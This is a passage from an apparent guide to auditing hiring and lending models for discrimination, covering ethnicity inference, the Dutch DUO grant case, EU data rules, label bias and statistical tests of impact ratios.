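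Legal and practical obstacles can prevent organisations from finding out which group each person belongs to. American lenders must not discriminate by race, yet they generally may not collect the race of people who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). American health plans do not know the race of most of their members, because collecting the data is expensive and many people fear discrimination if they answer.

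An organisation without the column has four ways to fill the gap:

| Route | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | They describe themselves; works for any characteristic, including disability | Some do not answer; the organisation now holds sensitive data |
| Link to official records | Nearly complete | Needs legal authority and a shared identifier; covers only what the state records |
| Infer from names and addresses | Cheap; works on old data without anyone's cooperation | Errors that can distort the result; no use for disability or religion in most cases |
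| Get grouped statistics from a statistics office | Nearly complete; the organisation never learns any individual's group | Slow; few organisations have access; someone must choose the comparisons in advance |

The obvious route for an employer is to ask new applicants, using a separate form that recruiters never see. American lenders may do something similar. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions that a lender can invite applicants to state their race, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and will not affect the decision.

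Some people will not answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 200 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the employer interviews 60 of them, or 30%. If it sends out the form after its decisions, perhaps 80% of those interviewed reply and 40% of those rejected. The employer then counts 48 interviews among 104 respondents and reports a selection rate of 46%. It should therefore ask before it decides, and show people who gave no answer in a separate row with their own selection rate. That row can be the largest in the table, as in one hiring dataset where about 60% of applicants gave no race.

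None of this helps much with old applications, since few people will fill in a form for an employer that turned them down two years ago. Linking applications to official records would work, but hardly any private employer has the authority to do it, so the remaining option is to infer each person's group.

### Inferring ethnicity from a surname and an address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses tables from the US census. Suppose an employer wants to classify one applicant and, for simplicity, that there are only two groups, Black and White. The figures in this example are invented.

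1. Look up the surname. Of the people who have it, 60% are Black and 40% are White.
2. Look up the neighbourhood. Of all Black people in the country, 1 in 10,000 live there, and of all White people, 4 in 10,000.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for White.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 2.2. The applicant has a 27% probability of being Black and a 73% probability of being White.

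As a formula:

P(group | surname, address) = P(group | surname) × P(address | group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. If Black immigrants from one country have distinctive surnames and mostly live in a few districts, the method's estimates for them will be wrong.

The analyst can then assign each person to a group if the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and leave everyone else out. Or the analyst can count each person partly in each group, so that this applicant counts as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a White one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities.

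### Errors that shrink the gap

In the simplest case, the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, and they make the gap look smaller. Say an employer selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the proxy is right 80% of the time for both. The people whom the proxy puts in group A are then 80% real As and 20% real Bs:

- measured rate for A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%
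- measured rate for B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

The measured gap is 12 points when the true gap is 20. The measured impact ratio is 0.74 instead of 0.60, which is still below four-fifths. But if the true rates were 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, the measured ratio would be 0.85, and the employer would wrongly conclude that it had passed.

An analyst who knows the proxy's accuracy can recover the true gap. With groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). Here that factor is 0.6, so a measured gap of 12 implies a true gap of 12 / 0.6 = 20. This correction works only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome, which is usually not the case when the proxy is an address.

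### Errors related to the outcome

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented lenders. Each has 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood (70 from group A and 30 from group B) and 100 in a poor one (30 from A and 70 from B). The proxy uses only the address, so it assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B.

One lender looks only at income, approving everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. Under the proxy, the 30 approved Bs are counted as As and the 30 rejected As as Bs, so the measured gap is 100 points. The other lender favours group B among people with the same income, approving 80% of Bs and 70% of As in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of Bs and 20% of As in the poor one. The true gap is still 10 points in A's favour because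 more As are rich, but the gap measured with the proxy is 46 points.

Splitting people by probability does better here. It gives a gap of exactly 40 points for the lender that looks only at income, and about 18 for the lender that favours B. The method has no error if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If As are approved more often than their B neighbours, which is what a fair-lending investigator would be looking for, the method understates the gap.

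Chen and colleagues took about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race, and estimated race again from the address alone. Assigning each person to a group when the estimated probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while dividing each person among groups in proportion to the probabilities understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The error was smaller at the low threshold because two opposite errors happened to offset each other, so a low threshold is not reliable either.

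An analyst who has only a proxy for race, such as address, should not report a single figure for the gap between groups. The analyst has one dataset with decisions and addresses and another with addresses and race, but cannot match individuals between them. Kallus and colleagues proved that such data cannot determine the true gap except under unrealistically strong conditions. The analyst can still find every value of the gap that fits both datasets.

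For the lender that favours B, the analyst would know that 73 of 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poor one got a loan, but not which ones. If the loans went to As wherever possible, 97 As and 3 Bs got one, a gap of 94 points in A's favour. If they went to Bs wherever possible, 43 As and 57 Bs got one, a gap of 14 points in B's favour. The true gap could be anywhere from −14 to 94, so a report of 46 would be little better than a guess. For the lender that looks only at income, the gap must be exactly 40, since everyone in a neighbourhood got the same decision.

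A range entirely above zero establishes a disparity even though nobody knows any individual's race, but a range that includes zero does not settle whether a disparity exists. Better proxies or further assumptions can narrow the range, but analysts should state any assumption they cannot test next to the result.

### Grouped statistics and the Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple points system to decide whose address to check. Students in vocational education, younger students and students registered near their parents got higher risk scores. DUO held no data on students' origins, and *DUO CUB*, a project page of the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, gives the GDPR as the reason.

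Suspicion arose outside DUO. In 2023 journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had defended students against it, and DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that 97% of the 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities. This was alarming but hard to interpret, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. The accounting firm PwC then investigated for the education ministry. It had no data on individual students' origins either, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. The minister explained this in written answers to parliament, Soepboer and Dijkgraaf's *Vragen van het lid Soepboer* (2024).

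Statistics Netherlands made a proper test possible because it holds data on where people and their parents were born. DUO sent it student records with citizen service numbers. The office linked the records to that data and returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. It gave figures only for groups of more than ten people. Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit, which did the analysis, learned any student's origin.

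Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these figures for students who received the grant in February 2014:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European migration background | Chance of reaching this stage, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Labelled high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
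| Home visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

The points system contained no question about origin, but two of its three criteria were proxies for it. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at research universities. The share was 42.1% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. The third criterion, age, partly offset the other two because students with a non-European background tended to be older.

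Most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had run, when staff manually chose whom to visit. Among students labelled high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that work instructions, such as one that excluded student housing from visits, may have contributed. A test of the points system alone would have revealed the factor of 2.0 but not the factor of 6.2.

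The statistics could not establish whether these students misused the grant more often. They made up 86.3% of the students whom DUO found to have misused it, but DUO had scrutinised them much more closely, and the random sample that could have corrected for this was too small.

The minister told parliament that the distortion now looked stronger than PwC's inquiry had suggested. Neighbourhood averages could easily make a gap look smaller, though PwC also asked somewhat different questions. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the authority's chairman said that DUO had not recorded migration background but had used other data to distinguish between students without objective justification. The government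 apologised and announced a €61 million compensation plan. It has since offered €2,000 each to about ten thousand students who had been fined or had to repay their grants, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

Holstege and colleagues, several of them from Algorithm Audit, used the same case to try a method that needs no group data. Their software repeatedly splits the students into clusters with similar characteristics to find those with unusually many high-risk labels, then checks the differences on data it has not used. The cluster with the highest rate contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. This matches the groups identified in the official statistics, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the points system gave extra points for these characteristics and the result largely reflects that rule. Only the official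 statistics connected the rule to migration background. The researchers recommend the tool as a starting point for human experts, and it could help an organisation decide which statistics to request.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

Most organisations cannot get help from a national statistics office. In the EU, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) has given them wider legal scope to collect the data themselves. The regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

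The old rule, Article 10(5), allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. So both the company that built the hiring model and the employer that uses it can now rely on this permission. The newly included organisations can rely on it only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* give the example of a scoring tool for permits or licences that shuts some groups out of public services. Article 4a does not require these organisations to test for bias.

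The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. An employer can probably show this for ethnicity, since data on synthetic applicants cannot show how real ones fared. An agency like DUO might find it harder, now that grouped statistics have proved sufficient in its case. Data on sex and age fall outside the special categories, so the employer does not need Article 4a for them, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the rules on special categories, because an inferred ethnicity is still information about ethnicity.

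The organisation must also limit re-use of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties or give them access. Read literally, this would prevent an outside auditor from receiving the ethnicity column, so the auditor would have to work with totals or have the employer run the tests.

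Finally, the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This makes it hard to check the correction a year later. The employer can keep the counts for each group, which let anyone recompute the rates, but it cannot test a new threshold or a new combination of groups without collecting the data again.

### The privacy objection

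People have good reason not to want their ethnicity recorded. The Dutch tax authority kept records of childcare allowance applicants' dual nationality that it should have deleted. The data protection authority called this processing discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million, as reported in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. An organisation that collects sensitive data to test for discrimination could later use the data to discriminate, or the data could be stolen.

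However, DUO had no record of its students' origins, yet it treated them unequally for more than ten years and could not have discovered this from its own files. The tax authority's case is mainly a reason to keep the data away from the people who make decisions and to delete it on time, as Article 4a requires. Organisations may not comply, so the Dutch arrangement, in which a separate body holds the data and releases only totals, is safer. Where that isn't available, collecting the data seems justified for decisions about jobs, loans or benefits, but much harder to justify for a system whose errors do little harm.

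### Small groups, overlapping groups and national categories

Even when every applicant's group is recorded, some groups may be too small to test reliably. If 10% of the employer's 400 female applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 40% of those 40 women are suitable, the true positive rate is calculated from only 16 women. Dividing them by age as well might leave only three or four. The employer could combine several years of applications, or report the counts and say that the group is too small to support a conclusion. It should not drop the group, because the model may make more errors for it than for the larger groups it belongs to. In the example that Lenders and Calders use to demonstrate the tool FairVis, a model that predicts high incomes wrongly rejects Black women more often than it does women or Black people as a whole.

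Rounding figures to protect privacy makes small groups harder still to measure. In the DUO figures for 2019, the system could not determine the risk of 40 students who were selected for a check, and 30 of them (75%) had a non-European background. Both counts are rounded to the nearest ten, so the true share could be below 60% or above 90%.

The same year shows how missing data can hide a disparity. Students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected for a check, but only 0.9 times as likely to be labelled high risk. DUO's system put students in a category of "unknown" risk when it had no address for their parents, and about 70% of the students in that category had a non-European background.

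Categories also differ between countries. BISG relies on American census tables for groups such as Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander. Statistics Netherlands records where people and their parents were born, so a student whose father came from Canada belongs to the same non-European group as one whose father came from Morocco. A student whose grandparents came from Suriname counts as Dutch, even if a landlord or recruiter might assume otherwise from her appearance, so Algorithm Audit could not test for bias against such students. The office changed its categories in 2022, replacing "Western" and "non-Western" with a division by continent. An employer that recruits in the Netherlands and the United States will need different questions in each country and should not average the answers.

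## Testing the training data

Once an employer knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can test its old applications before it trains a model on them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record where the data came from, including who assigned the labels and when.
2. Compare each group's share of the records with its share of the people whom the model will affect.
3. Compare how often each group has the favourable label.
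4. Check whether missing values or wrong labels are more common in one group than in another.
5. Find out how well the other features in the data, such as a postcode or a previous job, predict group membership.

The first step is easy to skip, but the results of the other steps are hard to interpret without it. For instance, if half of the applications came through a scheme in which staff recommended their friends, the records partly reflect who knows the staff.

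The second step needs a figure from outside the dataset. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a commercial platform to search for and shortlist candidates. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, yet the audit found none of them in the hiring pipeline. A toolkit that had only the agency's records would have compared the other age groups and left this one out of its results. The labour force may not be the ideal comparison, since older people may look for other kinds of work, but that could hardly explain their complete absence.

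### The usual measures and what they leave open

Suppose the employer has 10,000 old applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Recruiters marked 50% of the applicants from A and 30% of those from B as suitable.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | (records from A − records from B) / all records | (8,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.6 |
| Difference in label proportions | favourable share in A − favourable share in B | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
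| Ratio of label proportions | favourable share in B / favourable share in A | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |

Two of the results are both 0.6 by coincidence. One describes how many people are in each group, and the other describes how recruiters judged them. The documentation for AIF360, IBM's toolkit, calls the ratio "disparate impact", though it is not a legal finding.

AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* is zero when two groups have equal numbers of records. AWS treats this as balanced and suggests that users might want to rebalance a dataset whose CI is far from zero. But if 20% of the employer's future applicants will come from group B, a dataset with a CI of 0.6 represents them exactly. The measure also ignores the size of the dataset. Two thousand records from group B may be plenty to learn from, but a dataset of 100 people with the same CI would include only 20 from that group.

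The 20-point gap in labels has at least three possible explanations. Recruiters may have underrated applicants from group B. A smaller share of group B's applicants may have been suitable, perhaps because they went to worse schools. Or the gap may come from how the employer gathered the data, for example if most of group B applied in a year when there were few vacancies and recruiters were stricter. AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* says that whether a large difference is a problem "varies from one situation to another".

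Dividing the records by a relevant feature can narrow down the explanation. The employer's 10,000 applications might have been for two jobs:

| Job | Applicants from A | Marked suitable | Applicants from B | Marked suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 6,000 | 3,600 (60%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| Warehouse | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 1,500 | 300 (20%) |

Within each job there is no gap. The overall gap exists because most of group B applied for the job in which recruiters rejected a larger share of applicants. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists a measure for this situation, conditional demographic disparity, which would be zero here. But if the employer's advertisements steered group B towards the warehouse, dividing the data by job would hide that discrimination.

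Most of the other measures on AWS's list add little when the label is yes or no. For example, total variation distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure would both be 0.2, the same as the difference in label proportions. These measures are more useful when the label has several values, such as exam grades.

### When the labels are wrong

None of these measures shows whether the recruiters' verdicts were right. Unlike the health costs, the verdicts are meant to record the right quality, but they may be wrong for some people. Suppose recruiters made no mistakes about group A but recorded 20% of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable. The 600 people they marked as suitable are then 80% of the real number, which is 750. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly would give these results:

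| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really suitable | 4,000 | 750 |
| Recorded as suitable, and selected by the model | 4,000 | 600 |
| True positive rate according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Real true positive rate | 100% | 80% |

A toolkit would report no gap in true positive rates, even though the model misses one in five suitable people from group B. It would also report a false positive rate of zero and precision of 100% in both groups. The selection rates would differ, at 50% and 30%, but that gap would not be evidence of the error, because the rates would also differ with correct labels, at 50% and 37.5%.

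*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives the general relationship. If the labels are correct for everyone the model selects, the measured true positive rate equals the real one multiplied by the number of people who are actually suitable and divided by the number recorded as suitable. In group B, this is 0.8 × 750 / 600 = 1. An employer could correct the error if it knew the real number, but it normally has only the recorded one. Calibration has the same weakness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments with synthetic data in which a model remained calibrated to biased labels while its scores moved further from the true ones as the bias grew.

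To see how much this matters, researchers need data for which they know roughly what unprejudiced labels would be. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 American job openings. The CVs differed in the applicant's age but showed comparable skills, so employers that ignored age would have called back each age group at about the same rate. But callback rates were 18% lower for applicants aged about 50 than for those aged about 30, and 35% lower for those aged about 65.

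Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups and trained models to predict callbacks. They first applied a common remedy, randomly deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. The researchers measured fairness by subtracting the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones, so a positive figure means that the model favours younger applicants.

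According to the recorded callbacks, one of the models, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), had a difference of −3.1 percentage points, so it seemed to favour older people slightly. The researchers then corrected the labels in the test data. They estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, and used these estimates to move callbacks from some younger applicants to some older ones until the rates were equal. With the corrected labels, the same model had a difference of +4.2 points. A neural network had a difference of +9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline disparity of about 10%.

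The size of the hidden disparity is uncertain because the corrected labels are estimates, and nobody can check how good an invented applicant would have been at the job. The models also predicted callbacks only a little better than chance. The change of sign is more important than the size, because an employer relying on the recorded labels could have been wrong about which group its model was biased against.

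Unrepresentative data can make the error worse. Speaking Spanish made a callback more likely, and Sariola and colleagues resampled the CVs so that 90% of younger applicants spoke it but only 10% of older ones did. The neural network's difference was then about −11 points with the recorded labels and +27 points with the corrected ones.

### Checking labels and missing values

Few employers can run a field experiment, but an employer can ask new reviewers to judge a random sample of old applications with names and other signs of group membership removed. If the reviewers read 280 of the 1,400 applications from group B that recruiters rejected and find 30 suitable people, about 150 of the 1,400 were probably suitable. The reviewers should also read rejected applications from group A, since a similar share of suitable people there would suggest that the recruiters were strict with everyone. A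 reassuring result is weaker evidence than a worrying one, because the reviewers may share the recruiters' prejudices.

Software can suggest which labels to check. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted confident learning, in which a model trained on part of the data predicts the labels of the rest. The software flags each label that differs from a confident prediction, and the tester compares the rate of flags between groups. Their labels were outlines that annotators had drawn around objects in images, such as skin lesions, and the method also estimated whether the outlines were too large or too small.

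Parikh and colleagues warn that the flags may reflect the model's own systematic errors. For a real collection of skin images, each with only one outline, they could not attribute differences between skin tones to label error alone. The recruiters' labels would probably be hard to check this way. If recruiters consistently marked down the same kind of applicant, the model would learn to do the same and would agree with the wrong labels.

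The data scientist also needs to count missing values in each group. Suppose that years of experience are missing for 5% of group A and 25% of group B. If the data scientist deletes the incomplete records, 7,600 remain in group A and 1,500 in group B, and group B's share of the dataset falls from 20% to about 16%. The gap in labels will also change if recruiters rejected incomplete applications more often. The usual alternative is to fill each blank with the median of the whole dataset. That median comes mostly from group A, so a quarter of group B would be given a value typical of group A. The later tests are worth running both ways, to see whether the choice affects the result.

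### Features that reveal the group

Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity does not prevent a model from treating groups differently. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, describes an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. The tool learned from ten years of CVs to mark down any that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it.

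*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether the other features in a dataset reveal a person's group. The data scientist trains a second model to predict each person's group from those features, then calculates the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the second model gives a randomly chosen member of group B a higher score for belonging to B than it gives a randomly chosen member of group A. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Unlike a check of one column at a time, the test can detect features that are harmless separately but reveal the person's group in combination, such as a postcode and a first language.

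A high AUC shows that a hiring model could tell the groups apart, though the model may not do so. It also does not show which features to remove, because the same feature can reveal someone's group and be relevant to the job. If the features carry no information about the group, a model that uses only those features will select both groups at about the same rate. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore reassuring, provided the second model was good enough to find any pattern that existed.

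### Balanced data and fair models

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a disadvantaged group's records from the training data caused less discrimination than is commonly assumed, and that wrong labels combined with proxies could be far more damaging. They tested this on seven datasets by making controlled changes to the training data only. They removed some or all of the group's records, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly found that randomly removing records had no effect on its fairness measures, except in extreme cases.

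A plausible explanation is that if the same qualifications indicate suitability in both groups, a model can learn what it needs to know about group B from group A. Wrong labels do more harm because they train the model to give people from group B lower scores, and proxies allow it to identify them.

However, these experiments removed records at random, so the people who remained were still typical of their group. In real data, the missing people may differ from the rest. The test sets that Ceccon and colleagues call unbiased exclude the damage the researchers added, but keep any bias already in the original data. One of them uses the COMPAS reoffending records, whose labels depend on arrests.

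Having little data on a group matters more when that group's data looks different from everyone else's, as with faces. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) cites IBM's report that errors for darker-skinned women fell tenfold after the company retrained its face-analysis model on more diverse photographs. Ding and colleagues found no such improvement from adding data when they predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000. A model trained on 49,531 people surveyed in 1994 had a true positive rate 11.5 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. With about 1.6 million people surveyed in 2018, the gap was 14.8 points.

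Ding and colleagues explain that a photograph of a face contains enough information to get the answer right, so better data can push errors towards zero for every group. But a person's income isn't determined by facts such as age and education, so some errors will remain however many records there are. The two surveys are not perfectly comparable, because $50,000 was a much easier threshold to pass in 2018. Still, the result shows that a gap between groups can remain even with a much larger dataset.

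Balanced data can also produce an unfair model. If the employer added another 6,000 applications from group B, judged by the same recruiters in the same way, class imbalance would fall to zero, but the model would still miss one in five suitable people. Equal label rates don't guarantee fairness either. Sariola and colleagues' models favoured younger applicants after training on data with equal callback rates. An employer that finds an imbalance should first test the model on enough people from the smaller group, and decide later whether to reweight the data.

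### Conclusions that depend on the dataset

Ding and colleagues mainly studied UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 survey. More than 300 papers on fairness had used it, and AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn both offer it as a standard example. The task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. A simple model was right about 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. However, 88% of Black people and 89% of women in the United States earned less than $50,000, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income for everybody. The higher accuracy for these disadvantaged groups therefore doesn't show that the model worked best for them.

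"Retiring Adult" reconstructed the UCI Adult dataset with exact incomes and moved the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. The gaps in selection rates and true positive rates varied substantially, as did the accuracy lost in closing them, which was much greater near $25,000 than near $50,000. The conclusions about fairness in hundreds of papers therefore depended partly on the dataset's original threshold of $50,000.

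When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one US state and tested it on the others, its accuracy and its gap in selection rates could each rise or fall. But the gap barely changed between 2014 and 2018. These results come from one country and mostly one task, but they give our employer good reason not to rely on a provider's test from another region, even a recent one.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison with FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets. They combined the datasets with various protected characteristics to create 136 scenarios, and tested seven bias-reduction methods on each, plus an uncorrected model for comparison. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking changed considerably between scenarios. Often a method changed a score by no more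 than 0.01.

Simson and colleagues also looked for features of the datasets that could predict how well each method would work. The only one that mattered for all seven methods was how easily the other columns revealed a person's group, so it helps to run the AUC test before choosing a remedy. Nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States, so a method that did well on the collection may still fail on a European employer's applications.

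### Text and image collections too large to label

A language model or an image generator may learn from billions of web pages or pictures that don't record which group anyone belongs to. A group's share of the data is also hard to define. Deaf people's share could mean the pages about them, some of which may have hearing authors, or the pages they wrote, some of which may never mention deafness. Three methods give partial answers.

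The most direct way to test training data is corpus search, which finds every passage containing a given phrase. It can prove that something is in the data, such as a slur or the contents of a particular forum. It is worse at proving that something is absent, because the same idea may appear in other words, in another language or inside an image.

Term counts measure how often words for different groups appear, and which other words appear near them. Suppose "nurse" appears near "she" 90,000 times and near "he" 10,000 times. This establishes an association in the text, but the count does not distinguish a stereotype from a report about who works in hospitals. It will also include sentences such as "he thanked the nurse", where "he" is not the nurse. Some words for groups are ambiguous too, such as "black", which may describe a person or a car. For images, the counts usually come from captions,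 which may say "female doctor" for a woman but only "doctor" for a man.

The third method is to draw a random sample and have people label it. If 60 of 1,000 sampled images show darker-skinned women, their share of the collection is about 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The margin depends on the size of the sample, so it is about the same for a collection of a million images as for one of a billion. But small samples often miss rare material. If 3,000 sampled pages contain no instance of some kind of abuse, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than one page in a thousand, but a collection of a billion pages could still contain almost a million such pages. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody can reliably tell a stranger's ethnicity from a photograph.

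These methods are more useful in combination. A tester can count how often a term appears, then read 200 of the hits to estimate how many refer to the group. The tester can also sample the collection before and after the developer cleans it to see what the cleaning removed. A pornography filter, for instance, might discard sexual health advice for gay teenagers.

A share of 6% is high or low only compared with another figure, such as the group's share of the world's population or of the product's expected users. Zhang and colleagues require users of FairLMs's diagnostics for evaluation datasets to specify the groups and the reference distribution, and anyone testing training data should do the same. Even a sound result describes only the training data tested. Developers usually train a language model further on selected examples, so its answers must be tested separately.

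### Datasheets

Later testers can use these findings only if somebody writes them down. The usual form is a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet covers the dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

Poor documentation made UCI Adult hard to examine. Its description said only that the data came from the "1994 Census database", which could have meant any of several surveys. Ding and colleagues had to search more than 400 candidate variables and match them to the dataset row by row. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns. They needed this match to recover people's actual incomes and see how much results depended on the $50,000 threshold.

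A deployer may be unable to do this kind of investigation. *Applied and Filtered* reports that Barcelona Activa lacked key information about how its supplier's platform matched candidates to jobs and how the supplier had evaluated it. An employer buying a hiring model should therefore ask for the datasheet before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

Most documentation frameworks call for written descriptions. Ceccon and colleagues propose adding a "Data Bias Profile", with measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies, though they present it as a proof of concept. Numbers make it easier to compare two versions of a dataset, but the written explanation should appear alongside them. For our employer, the most valuable entry would record that a blind rereading suggested recruiters had rejected about 150 suitable people from group B. A tester who did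 not know this would see a true positive rate of 100% and probably approve the model.

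## Testing a model that scores or selects people

Once the employer has a trained model, the data scientist can compare its results with the tolerances in the profile: true positive rates within 5 points of each other and an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The opening example had a 15-point gap in true positive rates and an impact ratio of 0.64. Before acting on such figures, the employer needs to know how much of the gap could be due to chance and whether the test resembled the way the model will be used.

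### Setting up the test

The test needs applications that the model has not learned from and that resemble those it will screen. Setting aside a random tenth of the old applications isn't always enough, because the job or the applicants may have changed since. Training on older applications and testing on the most recent ones is usually better. The test data should include everyone the model would screen, even people who left fields blank. Developers should not use this data to choose between models. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best impact ratio, that ratio is partly due to luck and will probably be worse for new applicants.

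The threshold has to be the one the employer will use, because the ratio can change a lot with it. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average a fifth of a standard deviation below group A's. At a threshold that half of group A passes, 42% of group B passes and the ratio is 0.84. If the employer has fewer vacancies and, with the same model and applicants, raises the threshold until only 10% of group A passes, about 7% of group B passes and the ratio is 0.69.

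The data scientist then computes the rates for each group and reports the counts next to them, because readers can't tell how reliable a rate is without the counts.

### How much could be chance

Suppose a model selects 20 of 50 applicants from group B and 100 of 200 from group A. The selection rates are 40% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the model selected one fewer person from group B, the ratio would be 0.76.

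A confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/100 − 1/200) = 0.187

The 95% interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−1.96 × 0.187) to 0.80 × e^(1.96 × 0.187), or from about 0.55 to 1.15. The data are compatible with a model that puts group B at a serious disadvantage or one that slightly favours it. The test is inconclusive, so the employer should not report it as a pass.

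American courts usually ask a related question, whether chance could explain the difference in selection rates, according to Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. One common way to answer it is the two-sample z-test, which divides the difference by the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

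Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. In the example, p is 120/250, or 0.48, and z is 0.10/0.079, or 1.27. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance. A z of 1.27 means that 250 applicants were too few to tell whether the model treats the groups equally.

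Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths rule for disadvantaging men instead. The larger firm's result is more meaningful, but with a z-score of 1.63 it is still not statistically significant at the usual level.

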